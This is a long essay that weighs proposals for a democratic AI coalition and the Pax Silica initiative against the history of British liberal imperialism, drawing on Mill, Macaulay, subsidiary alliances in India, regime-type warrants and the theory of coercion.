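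Members of Amodei's coalition would formally be freer than Canada was under Britain, because they would keep their own foreign policies. But he expects AI to become the main source of military power. If he is right, a member without its own AI might depend on the leading members for defence much as Canada depended on Britain, and Mill's view of what the stronger party owes the weaker would then apply.

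### Whether empire followed from liberalism or betrayed it

Historians of political thought disagree about how liberals came to accept the argument for empire. Uday Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), thinks liberalism itself led them to accept it, because liberals took their own standard of reason to be universal and did not consider that Indians might have good reasons for living differently. He thinks Edmund Burke understood India better because he was willing to take an unfamiliar society on its own terms.

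Jennifer Pitts answers in *A Turn to Empire* (2005) that universal principles do not lead to empire by themselves. Jeremy Bentham, like Smith, held such principles and criticised European conquest. Pitts attributes later liberals' support for empire, which she considers a mistake, to changed political circumstances and to Europeans' growing confidence in their own superiority.

Mill's writing gives some support to both Mehta and Pitts. He put the exemption for "backward" societies beside his principle of liberty and did not seem to find it embarrassing, which suggests, as Mehta argues, that the exemption came easily to a liberal. But the exemption depends on a factual claim about Indians, and without that claim Mill's principle forbids ruling them for their own good, which supports Pitts. Pitts can also more easily explain why liberals of an earlier generation opposed conquest.

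In *Alibis of Empire* (2010), Karuna Mantena studies how the case for empire changed when the promise of improvement lost its appeal. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, British thinkers such as the jurist Henry Maine increasingly described native societies as bound together by custom and liable to collapse under reform. On this view, the job of British rule was to protect these societies from the damage done by contact with the modern world rather than to transform them, and that job had no obvious end. Mantena calls this argument an alibi because it located the reason for empire in the nature of the subject society and drew attention away from what the rulers wanted.

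Macaulay and Lugard illustrate the change. In his 1835 minute on Indian education, extracted in *On Empire and Education*, Macaulay proposed creating a class of people "Indian in blood and colour, but English in taste". They would be the first to benefit from British improvement and would pass European learning on to everyone else. By 1922 such a class existed and was asking for power. Lugard took seriously the objection that it was a disaffected minority that did not represent India, and he thought that educated Africans could not speak for their own peoples either. By this reasoning, the people who came closest to meeting Macaulay's conditions for self-government were unrepresentative because they had done so.

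If Mehta is right, a coalition led by sincere liberals could still treat other countries badly, because its leaders would mistake their own standards for universal ones. If Pitts is right, the coalition's conduct would depend more on circumstances, such as how far ahead the leading countries are and how sure of themselves they have become. Mantena's history suggests watching for the leading countries to replace the promise to share with explanations of why other countries can't be trusted with AI.

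### What a likeness of form can prove

A mother who stops her six-year-old from crossing a main road alone can make much the same argument. She has better judgement than the child, her decision is good for him, he might be run over if she let him cross, and he will make his own decisions when he grows up. She is right, so the argument's form can't be what made it wrong in India. The Allied occupation of Japan rested on similar claims in 1945 and ended in 1952, except in Okinawa and some smaller islands.

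The comparison can still help us to find the places where people fooled themselves last time. In the case of empire, the party that gained from the conclusion also judged every premise:

- **Better government.** In his 1835 minute Macaulay admitted that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic. He nevertheless ranked a single shelf of a good European library above all the literature of India and Arabia, and cited European scholars who he said agreed with him.
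- **Benefit.** Lugard wrote that, as far as he knew, Nigerian chiefs had never resented the limits on their power. But the governor could depose them, and they had to follow British advice on general policy, so they had good reasons not to complain to him.
- **A worse alternative.** Macaulay began his comparison with the disorder of the early eighteenth century. In the same speech he said that the Company had been making and unmaking Indian rulers since before 1765. It had therefore contributed to some of the instability that he credited it with ending.
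- **Temporary control.** The British decided when Indians and Africans were ready. The experts whom Lugard called unanimous, and the administrators who agreed with them, were people whom African independence would not have freed.

Macaulay understood this kind of problem when money was at stake. The Company had large claims against Indian revenues, and he asked how it could be trusted to defend India in a lawsuit that it was bringing against India. His answer was a compromise that kept shareholders' dividends at their old level and made Indian taxpayers cover any shortfall in the Company's assets. Parliament was to approve this on India's behalf, although Macaulay had told it that it did not represent Indians. He never asked whether Britain as a whole had the same conflict of interest as the Company.

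In his chapter on dependencies, Mill said that the best security for good government is that rulers answer to the people they govern. Making them answer to anyone else, he thought, was as likely to do harm as good. British settlers and rich Indian landowners could always get a hearing in London, but the poor could not. He proposed leaving India to a body of trained specialists with almost nothing to gain from governing badly, and he thought the East India Company, his former employer, had become such a body.

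A judge with a stake in the answer can still be right, but his verdict is weaker evidence because he might have given it whatever the truth was. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that British officials would have called India unready 95 times out of 100 if it was unready, and 90 times out of 100 if it was ready. Hearing them call it unready would then raise the odds that it was unready by only about 6%.

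The coalition's supporters are also judging a proposal they have a stake in. Most are Americans, and several run or have run companies that would sell the AI. But outsiders can challenge their judgment more easily than Indians could challenge Macaulay's. No Indian could vote against his bill, whereas the governments of Kenya and Brazil can publicly reject the coalition's premises, and can turn down its offer if they have another supplier. Journalists and rival scientists have been disputing the premises since 2024.

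Mill's comparison with childhood suggests a more specific safeguard. The law fixes the age at which a child becomes an adult, so a parent can't keep postponing it. A treaty on AI could similarly state in advance when a country becomes entitled to full access, and name a body outside the coalition to decide whether the country qualifies.

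## Democracy as a warrant to decide for others

A body that decides which countries qualify for AI needs a standard to judge them by. Liberal imperialists used how civilized a people was, and the coalition's supporters use a country's form of government. Either can serve as a warrant, the fact about a state that supposedly entitles it to decide for others. Democracy is a much better warrant than civilization, but it may still be too weak to justify some of what the coalition wants to do.

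### Regime type and civilizational rank

Civilization was once a legal category. In *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883), the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage peoples. He gave full legal recognition only to the civilized, and partial recognition to China, Persia and Japan. The rank belonged to a whole people, and many writers explained it by race, so an Indian could not escape it by getting an education or supporting a different ruler.

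Regime type is a judgement about a government, not its people, and it can change quickly. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg has more than 4,200 experts score the world's political systems. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law, and V-Dem listed the country among states becoming more autocratic. A year later, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) put South Korea in V-Dem's highest category.

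The criteria are also public, and anyone who doubts a V-Dem score can download the data behind it. V-Dem calls a country an electoral democracy if it has free and fair multiparty elections and enough freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also protects civil liberties and has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of the standard for electoral democracy, and a closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. About 61% of V-Dem's experts are natives or residents of the country they mainly score, whereas Macaulay ranked Indian literature without knowing Sanskrit.

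Published criteria do not guarantee fair treatment, however. In the 1850s the Western powers made Japan sign treaties that exempted their citizens there from Japanese courts, on the ground that Japanese law was uncivilized. Japan rewrote its legal codes on European models, and Britain gave up the privilege in 1899. Twenty years later Japan asked the Paris peace conference to put a clause on racial equality into the covenant of the League of Nations. Eleven of the seventeen votes were in favour, but Woodrow Wilson, as chair, ruled that the clause needed unanimity. Japan had met the legal standard, but other countries still would not declare it their equal. A coalition could fail in the same way by not admitting a country that met all its standards.

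Acting on a judgement about a government can also hurt the people who live under it. Amodei says the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does, but they too would go without whatever the coalition withheld from China.

### Why the coalition's supporters rely on regime type

Even Zelikow and colleagues, the most cautious of the writers, want the United States and its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in AI. The proposals give three main reasons for making democracy the test.

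Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the best AI to shape the rules for everybody's AI, and it wants elected governments to have that responsibility. One argument for this is accountability, since voters in a democracy, unlike Chinese citizens, can dismiss a government that misuses AI.

Another argument is that democracies have more internal limits on repression. In any country, AI could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but democracies have other protections. Amodei's American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the army as a police force.

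The strongest reason is that an AI-enabled autocracy might be permanent. Amodei thinks its people could not overthrow it, since they would have no comparable AI of their own. A balance of power between countries would not help them, because the world could split into spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government safe from the others and free to repress its own population. At present, bad government is often reversible. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed about 70% of the slides towards autocracy in the current worldwide wave. If AI ended such recoveries, the difference between a government that voters can remove and one that nobody can would matter much more than it does now.

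Anthropic adds evidence about safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When tested with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese laboratories, but they have little to do with elections, because any government, elected or not, could require more testing or allow less.

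Amodei goes further than any of this when he suggests that people may no longer be able to accept autocracy. His comparison with the end of feudalism is odd, because his main fear is that AI will make autocracy work better than ever. He must therefore mean that autocracy with AI would be so dangerous that nobody *should* accept it.

It then matters who rejects the Chinese government. The Chinese would be deciding for themselves, but Americans who rejected it on their behalf would be making a decision that liberals normally leave to the people concerned. Amodei does not say which he has in mind. His proposed taboo on the worst uses of AI avoids this difficulty, because it would also condemn a democracy that used AI for mass surveillance.

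### Whom an election authorises

The US presidential election of 1900 was partly about whether to keep the Philippines, which the United States had taken from Spain two years earlier. The Democratic platform called imperialism the paramount issue of the campaign. William McKinley, who wanted to keep the islands, beat William Jennings Bryan, who opposed keeping them. It is hard to see how this victory gave McKinley authority not just over Americans but also over seven million Filipinos, who had no vote and many of whom were fighting his army.

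Political theorists disagree about who should have a say in such a decision. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argues that this principle reaches much further than most of its supporters realise. Before a vote, nobody knows which options will come up or which will win, so the electorate has to include everyone who might be affected by any of them. For a powerful country, that means nearly everyone on earth. Goodin does not expect a world electorate soon, so he also considers second-best remedies, such as limiting what states may do to outsiders or making them pay compensation.

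Taken literally, the principle gives people votes they clearly should not have. In Robert Nozick's example, four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all four, but they do not get to vote on it. A rise in US interest rates affects Kenyan borrowers, but few people think Kenyans should therefore help elect the American president.

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), Arash Abizadeh defends the narrower principle that a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, citizen or not. Since border guards use force against foreigners, he concludes that citizens have no right to settle border policy by themselves. David Miller replied in 2010 that border controls do not coerce people in the relevant sense, because coercing someone means forcing them to do a particular thing, while a closed border stops them from doing one thing and leaves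 them free to do many others.

A ban on exporting chips is much like a closed border. If Miller is right, a country that refuses to sell chips to Kenya does not coerce Kenya, even if the refusal is mean or unwise. But his reply gets weaker as Kenya has fewer other suppliers. If AI is as important as Amodei expects and the coalition is the only supplier, a refusal comes close to forcing Kenya to accept whatever terms the coalition offers. A rule about who may rent a data centre in Southeast Asia is harder to defend on Miller's grounds, because it restricts what people abroad may do with chips they already have.

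Supporters of the coalition can reply that the Chinese government has even less of a mandate, because no free election authorises it. A coalition of every democracy in the world would answer to 26% of the world's people, by Nord and colleagues' count. Liberal democracies alone would answer to 7%, and the United States to about 4%. So a broad coalition would have a better claim to make rules for everyone than either China or the United States acting alone, but it would still be making rules for three-quarters of humanity without having asked them.

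### Conduct at home and conduct abroad

In his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026, Robert Wright objects that Americans judge China by how it treats its own citizens, when other countries have more reason to care how it treats *them*. By his account, China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign state since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew a month later. Since then, he says, the United States has violated the UN Charter by invading Grenada, Panama and Iraq, bombing Serbia, and killing Iran's top military commander in a 2020 air strike on Iraqi soil. It then attacked Iran in June 2025 and invaded Venezuela in January 2026.

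Current Affairs makes a similar argument and concludes that China is the more trustworthy of the two countries. Wright does not go that far. He accepts for the sake of argument that an authoritarian superpower would be dangerous in its own way, and says he takes no comfort in the thought of China reaching transformative AI first.

The record makes China look a bit better than it should. It leaves out smaller uses of force, such as the 1988 clash at Johnson South Reef, in which the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese. China was also much weaker than the United States for most of the period, which may partly explain its restraint. Nobody has seen how it would behave with a large military lead.

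However, the history of democratic empires supports Wright's main point. The Third Republic, which had votes for all men and a free press, built most of France's modern colonial empire. In 1885 Jules Ferry, a former prime minister, told the elected Chamber of Deputies that superior races had a right over inferior ones because they had a duty to civilize them. Britain roughly tripled its electorate in February 1918, but this did not make the army answerable to Indians. Fourteen months later, troops under a British commander killed at least 379 people at a public gathering in Amritsar.

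Liberal states have almost never fought one another, but they have fought many wars against non-liberal states. The political scientist Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that both facts have the same source. Liberal states trust governments that rest on consent, and for the same reason they distrust those that do not. If he is right, the members of a democratic coalition would be at peace with one another but might be more aggressive towards countries outside it.

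Defenders of democracy can reply that it gave the victims of empire a way to fight back. In *Reflections on Gandhi* (1949), Orwell pointed out that Gandhi's methods relied on publicity and could hardly work in a country where opponents of the regime disappear in the middle of the night. In April 1962 about nine in ten French voters approved the agreement that led to Algerian independence. That is a real advantage over autocracy, though the vote came only after more than seven years of war.

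AI might weaken that advantage. France fought in Algeria largely with conscripts, so French families had a personal reason to want the war to end. A democracy that fights with autonomous drones would give its voters much less reason to object, because it would not need to send their children to fight.

### When a member stops being democratic

According to Nord and colleagues, the United States ceased to be a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.75 to 0.57, mostly because Congress failed to hold the president to account and the media became less free. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall since 2000. Five of them had military coups, and in the sixth, Tunisia, the president seized extra powers. The American scores for elections did not fall, but V-Dem reassesses most of those only in election years.

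*Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a survey by the Washington research group Freedom House, still rates the United States Free, but lowers its score from 84 to 81 out of 100. That is the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, and the same as South Africa's, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). The United States has lost 12 points since 2005, and Freedom House found larger losses in only two other Free countries, Nauru and Bulgaria.

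Both surveys show change in the same direction but differ on how far it has gone. In a commentary at the back of the V-Dem report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between categories arbitrary and some of the report's language inflated. But they accept the American figures and call them the big story of the year.

A coalition's membership would depend heavily on its choice of cut-off. If it admitted only countries that V-Dem classes as liberal democracies, Taiwan and the Seychelles could join but the United States, Britain and Canada could not, although all three are close to the cut-off. The table shows how V-Dem classed some likely members at the end of 2025. The middle column lists countries that have signed an American-led declaration on AI security, and the last column lists others that the coalition proposals mention or depend on.

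| V-Dem category | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Australia, Japan, South Korea | Netherlands, New Zealand, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Israel, United Kingdom, United States | Canada |
| Electoral autocracy | India, Singapore | Ukraine |
| Closed autocracy | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | |

Officials from the ten countries in the middle column signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The United States has also been building a wider AI consortium called Pax Silica, a name that recalls the Pax Britannica (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Four of the declaration's ten signatories are autocracies by V-Dem's standards. Washington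 may have good reasons to work with them, since Gulf states have money and energy for data centres. But a group that includes Qatar can't claim authority over other countries on the grounds that its members are democracies.

The table includes Ukraine because Amodei names it as a democracy under attack that AI should help to defend. V-Dem's classification does little to weaken Ukraine's case for help, which rests on Russia's invasion. As Wright remarks, the invasion was illegal because Ukraine is sovereign, whatever its form of government.

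Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies second in his list of threats, based on who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power, and who has a history of repression. The United States would probably come first on the first two criteria, so China's place at the top depends heavily on its record of repression, which a democracy could match if it decayed far enough.

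Amodei's remedies for abuse at home are mainly legal. He says the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now use the recordings to work out who is loyal. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee autonomous weapons. In the United States, those branches include Congress, but Nord and colleagues find that legislative constraints on the president lost a third of their value in 2025 and are at their lowest in over 100 years. Amodei would therefore be relying on a check that is already failing.

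He wants stronger outside checks on companies. Under his June proposal (described in Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*), third parties would test the most powerful models, and the state could block or reverse the release of any that independent assessors found unacceptably risky. A coalition could apply the same idea to governments by having assessors whom no member controls check each member's use of AI.

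The coalition would then have to act on the findings. After a group of colonels seized power in Greece in 1967, the Council of Europe prepared to suspend the country, which withdrew in December 1969 before the vote. NATO kept Greece as a member throughout because it valued the country's position in the eastern Mediterranean. An AI coalition could manage without Canada, but it would lose most of its compute if it expelled the United States.

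Defenders can fairly reply that backsliding is often temporary and that one bad presidency should not permanently disqualify a country. V-Dem's research suggests that most recoveries come around the end of the first electoral cycle. A coalition could therefore suspend a member's privileges and restore them later, provided the member's government has not used its AI to make itself impossible to vote out.

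### Decent peoples and the concert of democracies

The argument that democracies may decide for undemocratic countries is hardest to make about a country that respects basic rights and threatens nobody. John Rawls called the people of such a country "decent" in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), and invented one, Kazanistan, as an example. Only Muslims can hold high office there, but the government tolerates other religions, protects basic human rights, consults every group before making important decisions, and has no aggressive aims toward its neighbours. Rawls argued that liberal countries should treat Kazanistan as an equal, and that their governments should not use sanctions, or even subsidies, to make it more liberal.

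On Rawls's view, the incentive Amodei proposed in 2024 would be wrong, at least when the coalition offered it to a decent people, because it required them to support promoting democracy. Amodei's 2026 standards are easier to reconcile with Rawls. Kazanistan could reject AI-powered repression without holding elections, though it might struggle to provide courts and a legislature able to stop its executive.

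Many liberals think Rawls was too generous to illiberal governments. Kok-Chor Tan argues that tolerating such a government can mean abandoning the dissidents who live under it. A Christian in Kazanistan who can never hold high office may be glad of some outside pressure. Rawls answered that a decent people is more likely to reform itself if others respect it, and that contempt causes resentment. This is partly an empirical claim, and probably true of only some countries.

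Real countries are difficult to place in Rawls's categories. Singapore might count as decent. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates look more like benevolent absolutisms, which respect human rights but give their people no real part in political decisions, though critics would say that even this description is too generous. Still, none of the three is much like North Korea, and a rule that only separates democracies from autocracies would treat all four alike.

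Rawls's question became practical in 2006, when G. John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a Concert of Democracies in the final report of the Princeton Project on National Security. Members would promise not to use force against one another, to hold regular free elections, and to protect their citizens' rights through independent courts. If the United Nations could not be reformed, the Concert could authorise military action by a supermajority vote. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a similar League of Democracies.

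Critics of the proposed league of democracies doubted that its members would have enough in common. Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2008 that countries such as India and South Africa often disagreed with Washington about intervention, and that after the invasion of Iraq many would see the league as an American tool. Charles Kupchan thought it would deepen the divide with China and Russia, whose cooperation the democracies needed. The league was never founded, but in 2021 Joe Biden hosted a Summit for Democracy, which had no formal powers. He invited Iraq, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo but left out Hungary and Singapore, so which countries counted as democracies already depended on diplomatic convenience.

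The AI coalition has a better chance of attracting democracies because it can offer them chips, but that doesn't settle the doubt about whether they would agree once they had joined. Ikenberry and Slaughter said much more than Amodei has about how their members would vote. But as Carothers saw, their voting rule would not have stopped outsiders from regarding the group as American.

### Which powers regime type could justify

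Any state may defend itself, including Kazanistan and Ukraine, so democracies need no special warrant to do so. Several states may also pool their chips and drones for defence. Regime type is useful evidence about which states are dangerous, but only alongside evidence about how a government behaves towards its neighbours.

Regime type can often justify a refusal to sell. Anthropic describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people on a huge scale. A seller who knows this has a good reason to refuse to supply chips, whether or not China threatens anyone abroad. That reason applies equally to a democracy that does the same thing, and much less to Singapore. The reason also becomes harder to rely on as the coalition approaches a monopoly, because refusing to sell then gives the coalition more control over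 the buyer.

A good form of government does not by itself give a country the right to make rules for others. The coalition may attach conditions to what it sells, for example that the buyer must not use the chips to track dissidents. It would have a stronger case for doing so if its own members accepted the same conditions and inspectors. But general rules for Kenyans would need some authority from Kenyans, which an American or Dutch election cannot provide.

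Regime type by itself does not justify regime change. Even Mill, who defended despotism in India, thought foreign armies should generally not free a people from its own rulers, because a people that had not won its freedom would not keep it for long. The occupation of Japan is a good counterexample, but it followed a war that Japan started. More recent attempts have gone badly. The United States and its allies overthrew the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, and spent years trying to build democracies there. Nord and colleagues now class Iraq as an electoral autocracy and Afghanistan as a closed autocracy.

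## Benefits for states that join, and the subsidiary alliances of British India

Many governments may have to decide whether to join a democratic AI coalition, though few need to fear that it will overthrow them. The coalition's supporters say that states that join will benefit.

The East India Company also offered Indian rulers military protection, through subsidiary alliances. In return, a ruler paid the Company and gave it control of his foreign relations. He kept his throne and often got the protection, but it is much less clear whether he or his subjects were better off.

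### How a subsidiary alliance worked

The Company had lent troops to Indian rulers for decades, as the French had before it. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, turned the practice into a system. The details varied, but the usual treaty had four parts:

1. The Company stationed a force of Indian soldiers under British officers in or near the ruler's territory. He paid for the force but did not command it.
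2. He paid a yearly subsidy in cash. If he fell behind, or the Company wanted a safer source of money, he ceded land and the Company collected the taxes itself.
3. He accepted a British Resident at his court, a diplomat who handled all business between the two governments. The more he relied on the troops, the harder it became to ignore the Resident's advice.
4. He gave up independent diplomacy. He could not negotiate with other states or employ other Europeans without British consent, and the Company arbitrated his quarrels with his neighbours.

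In return, the Company promised to defend the ruler against foreign enemies and usually against rebels as well. These terms reinforced one another, because a ruler who spent his revenue on the Company's soldiers could afford fewer of his own, and without diplomacy of his own he could not look for another protector.

### Hyderabad and Awadh

The Nizam, who ruled Hyderabad in southern India, had reason to want protection. In 1795 the Marathas, a rival confederacy to his west, defeated him and made him promise them land and a large indemnity. The Company had refused to help him, and he turned to French officers, who built him a corps of about 14,000 men.

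Wellesley wanted that corps gone, because Britain was at war with France and he expected to fight Tipu Sultan of Mysore, who was seeking French help. In a treaty of September 1798, the Nizam agreed to dismiss the French officers and take six battalions from the Company instead of two. The six battalions had about 6,000 men and cost him roughly 2.4 million rupees a year.

A second treaty, in October 1800, enlarged the force again and replaced the cash payments with land. The Nizam permanently gave up the territory he had gained from Mysore in 1792 and 1799 while fighting on the Company's side. The Company declared that it had no concern with his family, subjects or servants, and that his authority over them was absolute. Amodei similarly promises that each member of his coalition would retain "full authority over its own affairs".

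The Company soon broke its promise, and by 1804 it was helping to choose the Nizam's chief minister. British officers also came to lead a second force, the Hyderabad Contingent, which he had to pay for on top of the land he had ceded. By 1853 he owed the Company more than 4 million rupees for the Contingent and had to assign the Company the revenues of Berar, a rich cotton-growing province.

Awadh, on the northern plains, lost more. Its ruler, Saadat Ali Khan, owed his throne to the British and agreed in 1798 to pay them 7.6 million rupees a year. Wellesley then insisted that he disband most of his own army and pay for a larger British force, which raised the bill to about 13 million. Saadat Ali protested that he had kept up his payments. Wellesley told him to hand over either his whole government or enough land to cover the cost.

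In November 1801 Saadat Ali ceded more than half his territory, land that yielded about 13.5 million rupees a year. He also promised to govern the rest well and follow the advice of the Company's officers. His successors remained loyal and lent the Company more than 20 million rupees around the time of its war with Nepal. But in February 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed what was left of Awadh on the grounds that its kings had broken the promise of good government. William Sleeman, a Resident who had documented the misrule in detail, had advised against annexation.

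### Munro's criticism and Wellesley's defence

Thomas Munro had spent seven years governing the land that the Nizam ceded in 1800. In August 1817 he wrote to the governor-general, Lord Hastings, that a subsidiary force tended to make the government of any country that had one "weak and oppressive".

Munro argued that British protection weakened a ruler's incentive to govern well. Indians had usually got rid of a bad ruler through a palace coup, a rebellion or a foreign conquest, and British troops prevented all three. A ruler who relied on foreigners for his safety had no reason to be energetic, and he had little reason to treat his subjects well if their hatred could not hurt him. Munro accepted that the system brought peace, but he thought Indians lost their independence and self-respect in exchange. He also predicted that some of the ruler's own officers would always urge him to break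 free, and that the system would therefore "destroy every government which it undertakes to protect".

In 1804 Wellesley had the Resident at Hyderabad told that the alliances should put Indian states in "such a degree of dependence on the British power" that they could not combine against it. This doesn't show that the states failed to benefit, since an arrangement that one side makes for its own reasons can still benefit the other.

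Wellesley's defenders could point to real dangers. Napoleon had landed in Egypt in July 1798 and hoped to join forces with Tipu. After 1800 Hyderabad no longer had to fear conquest by the Marathas. Wellesley's defenders could also cite the case of Jaipur, whose alliance the Company dropped after he went home, when it was trying to reduce its commitments. Over the following decade, Maratha and Pathan armies repeatedly plundered Jaipur and its neighbours. The British official Charles Metcalfe reported in 1816 that small states were asking for protection, which they thought the strongest power in India had always owed them. Jaipur signed a new treaty in 1818.

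Munro compared the alliances with a situation in which subjects could still overthrow their ruler, while Wellesley compared them with one in which the Marathas or the French might take the country. They could both be right about Hyderabad, where the alliance may have made the Nizam safer and his peasants worse off.

Munro's prediction came true in Awadh but not in Hyderabad, which outlasted British rule and joined India only in 1948, after Indian troops invaded. More than 500 princely states still existed in 1947. They survived largely because Britain gave up annexation after the rebellion of 1857, a decision on which the princes had no vote.

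Being a protected state may also have been better than being a British province. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010), the economist Lakshmi Iyer compared districts governed directly by the British with districts governed by princes. The British might have annexed the more promising places, so she relied on Dalhousie's policy of taking over states whose rulers died without a natural heir, since whether a ruler left an heir was largely a matter of luck. She found that the directly ruled districts had fewer schools, health centres and roads decades after independence. This is evidence that indirect rule was better than annexation, but it doesn't show how Hyderabad would have done on its own.

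### What AI coalitions offer and ask

Amodei's coalition would offer chips, defence and faster approval of medicines in return for export controls, common safety rules and a ban on AI-powered repression. A chip in a Norwegian data centre can't also be in a Kenyan one, so a coalition with too few chips has to turn some countries away. But if American and European regulators agree on how to test a new cancer drug, Kenya can rely on their work without taking anything from them. A coalition that kept Kenya out of this arrangement would only be trying to make staying outside the coalition less attractive. Amodei does not propose this, and he wants developing countries to benefit.

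Pax Silica, the US government's own coalition, has different rules. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished models. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the first seven countries to sign its declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), from Norway's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, listed seven more by May: the Philippines, Finland, India, Norway, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

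Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August. Early news reports named the Netherlands as one of the first, but Norway's list of signatories in May did not include it. Taiwan cooperates without having signed, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

The signatories promise fairly little in the declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to everything from chips to frontier models. In return, they intend to work together to protect sensitive technology, cooperate on screening investment, and build only networks and data centres free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The declaration specifies no quantities of chips and, as Mondaq notes, does not seem to bind anyone as a treaty would. The Nizam's treaty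 was much harsher, but it obliged the Company to defend him.

Norway's trade minister said that membership might give Norwegian companies better access to advanced technology, which is a modest and believable hope. Israel's head of AI policy, Erez Askal, made a broader case in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. He said that no country builds technological sovereignty in isolation, and that alliances strengthen it. Helberg argues that the members are escaping an existing dependence on overconcentrated supply chains. In Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, he presents the initiative as a refusal to be blackmailed. He has a point, since China dominates the refining of several minerals that chipmakers need. But a country that replaces a Chinese supplier with an American one still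 depends on a foreign supplier.

Critics are more worried about who makes the rules. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the United States sets the political, monetary and regulatory terms, and that it prefers to deal with European countries one at a time because a divided Europe is easier to manage. Wellesley also signed his treaties with one ruler at a time, for a similar reason. Some people call Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply, according to a Carnegie Endowment article (2026). But the article also finds that the promise of access came without licensing requirements, at least as of March 2026.

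The members have since taken on more commitments. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI in June 2026, favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Amodei wants his coalition to coordinate safety rules, while Washington is asking its partners to regulate lightly. Both requests concern a country's own laws, and a small country might find either awkward to refuse.

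The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories agree on what they need to protect, including chipmaking know-how, ports and data networks. They also plan working groups on policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. The American government now calls AI "super intelligence", but according to a footnote, some signatories take the term to mean only artificial intelligence.

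Neither declaration has anything like Amodei's ban on AI-powered repression. That is a serious omission if Munro was right about incentives. A government that gets surveillance software and drones from its allies has less to fear from its own people, just as the Nizam had less to fear when British battalions protected him. Amodei's standards would deal with this problem if members enforced them. Pax Silica, which includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, does not try to deal with it.

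### The Gulf chip agreement

The United States' agreement with the United Arab Emirates has more definite terms. The two governments announced an AI Acceleration Partnership in May 2025, and Helberg praised their work on it thirteen months later, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

The White House set out the main terms in a fact sheet. The Emirates would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. They would also bring their national security rules closer to American ones and stop American technology from leaking to others. The Commerce Department announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run its data centres.

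The chips still needed American approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

The deal resembles Hyderabad's in some ways. G42 said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, much as the Nizam dismissed his French officers. Foreign companies will operate the most valuable equipment on the campus. But the Nizam paid by giving up land, while the Emirates will own their American investments and can expect a return on them. The Emirates can also bargain, because they have energy and money that American AI companies badly want. A poorer country would probably get worse terms.

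### Offers, threats and baselines

The Nizam in 1798 and Saadat Ali in 1801 both signed subsidiary treaties, but the first looks more like an offer and the second more like a threat. Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, the situation we compare it with.

Robert Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969) that an offer would make someone better off than in the normal and expected course of events, and a threat would make them worse off. But "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. In one of his examples, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick calls it a threat because the slave would prefer what ought to happen.

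Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), uses a moral baseline throughout, which depends on what the person making the proposal has a right to do. An agreement isn't coerced just because one party had no good alternative. A patient with gangrene may have to choose between amputation and death, but the surgeon who proposes to operate is not threatening her.

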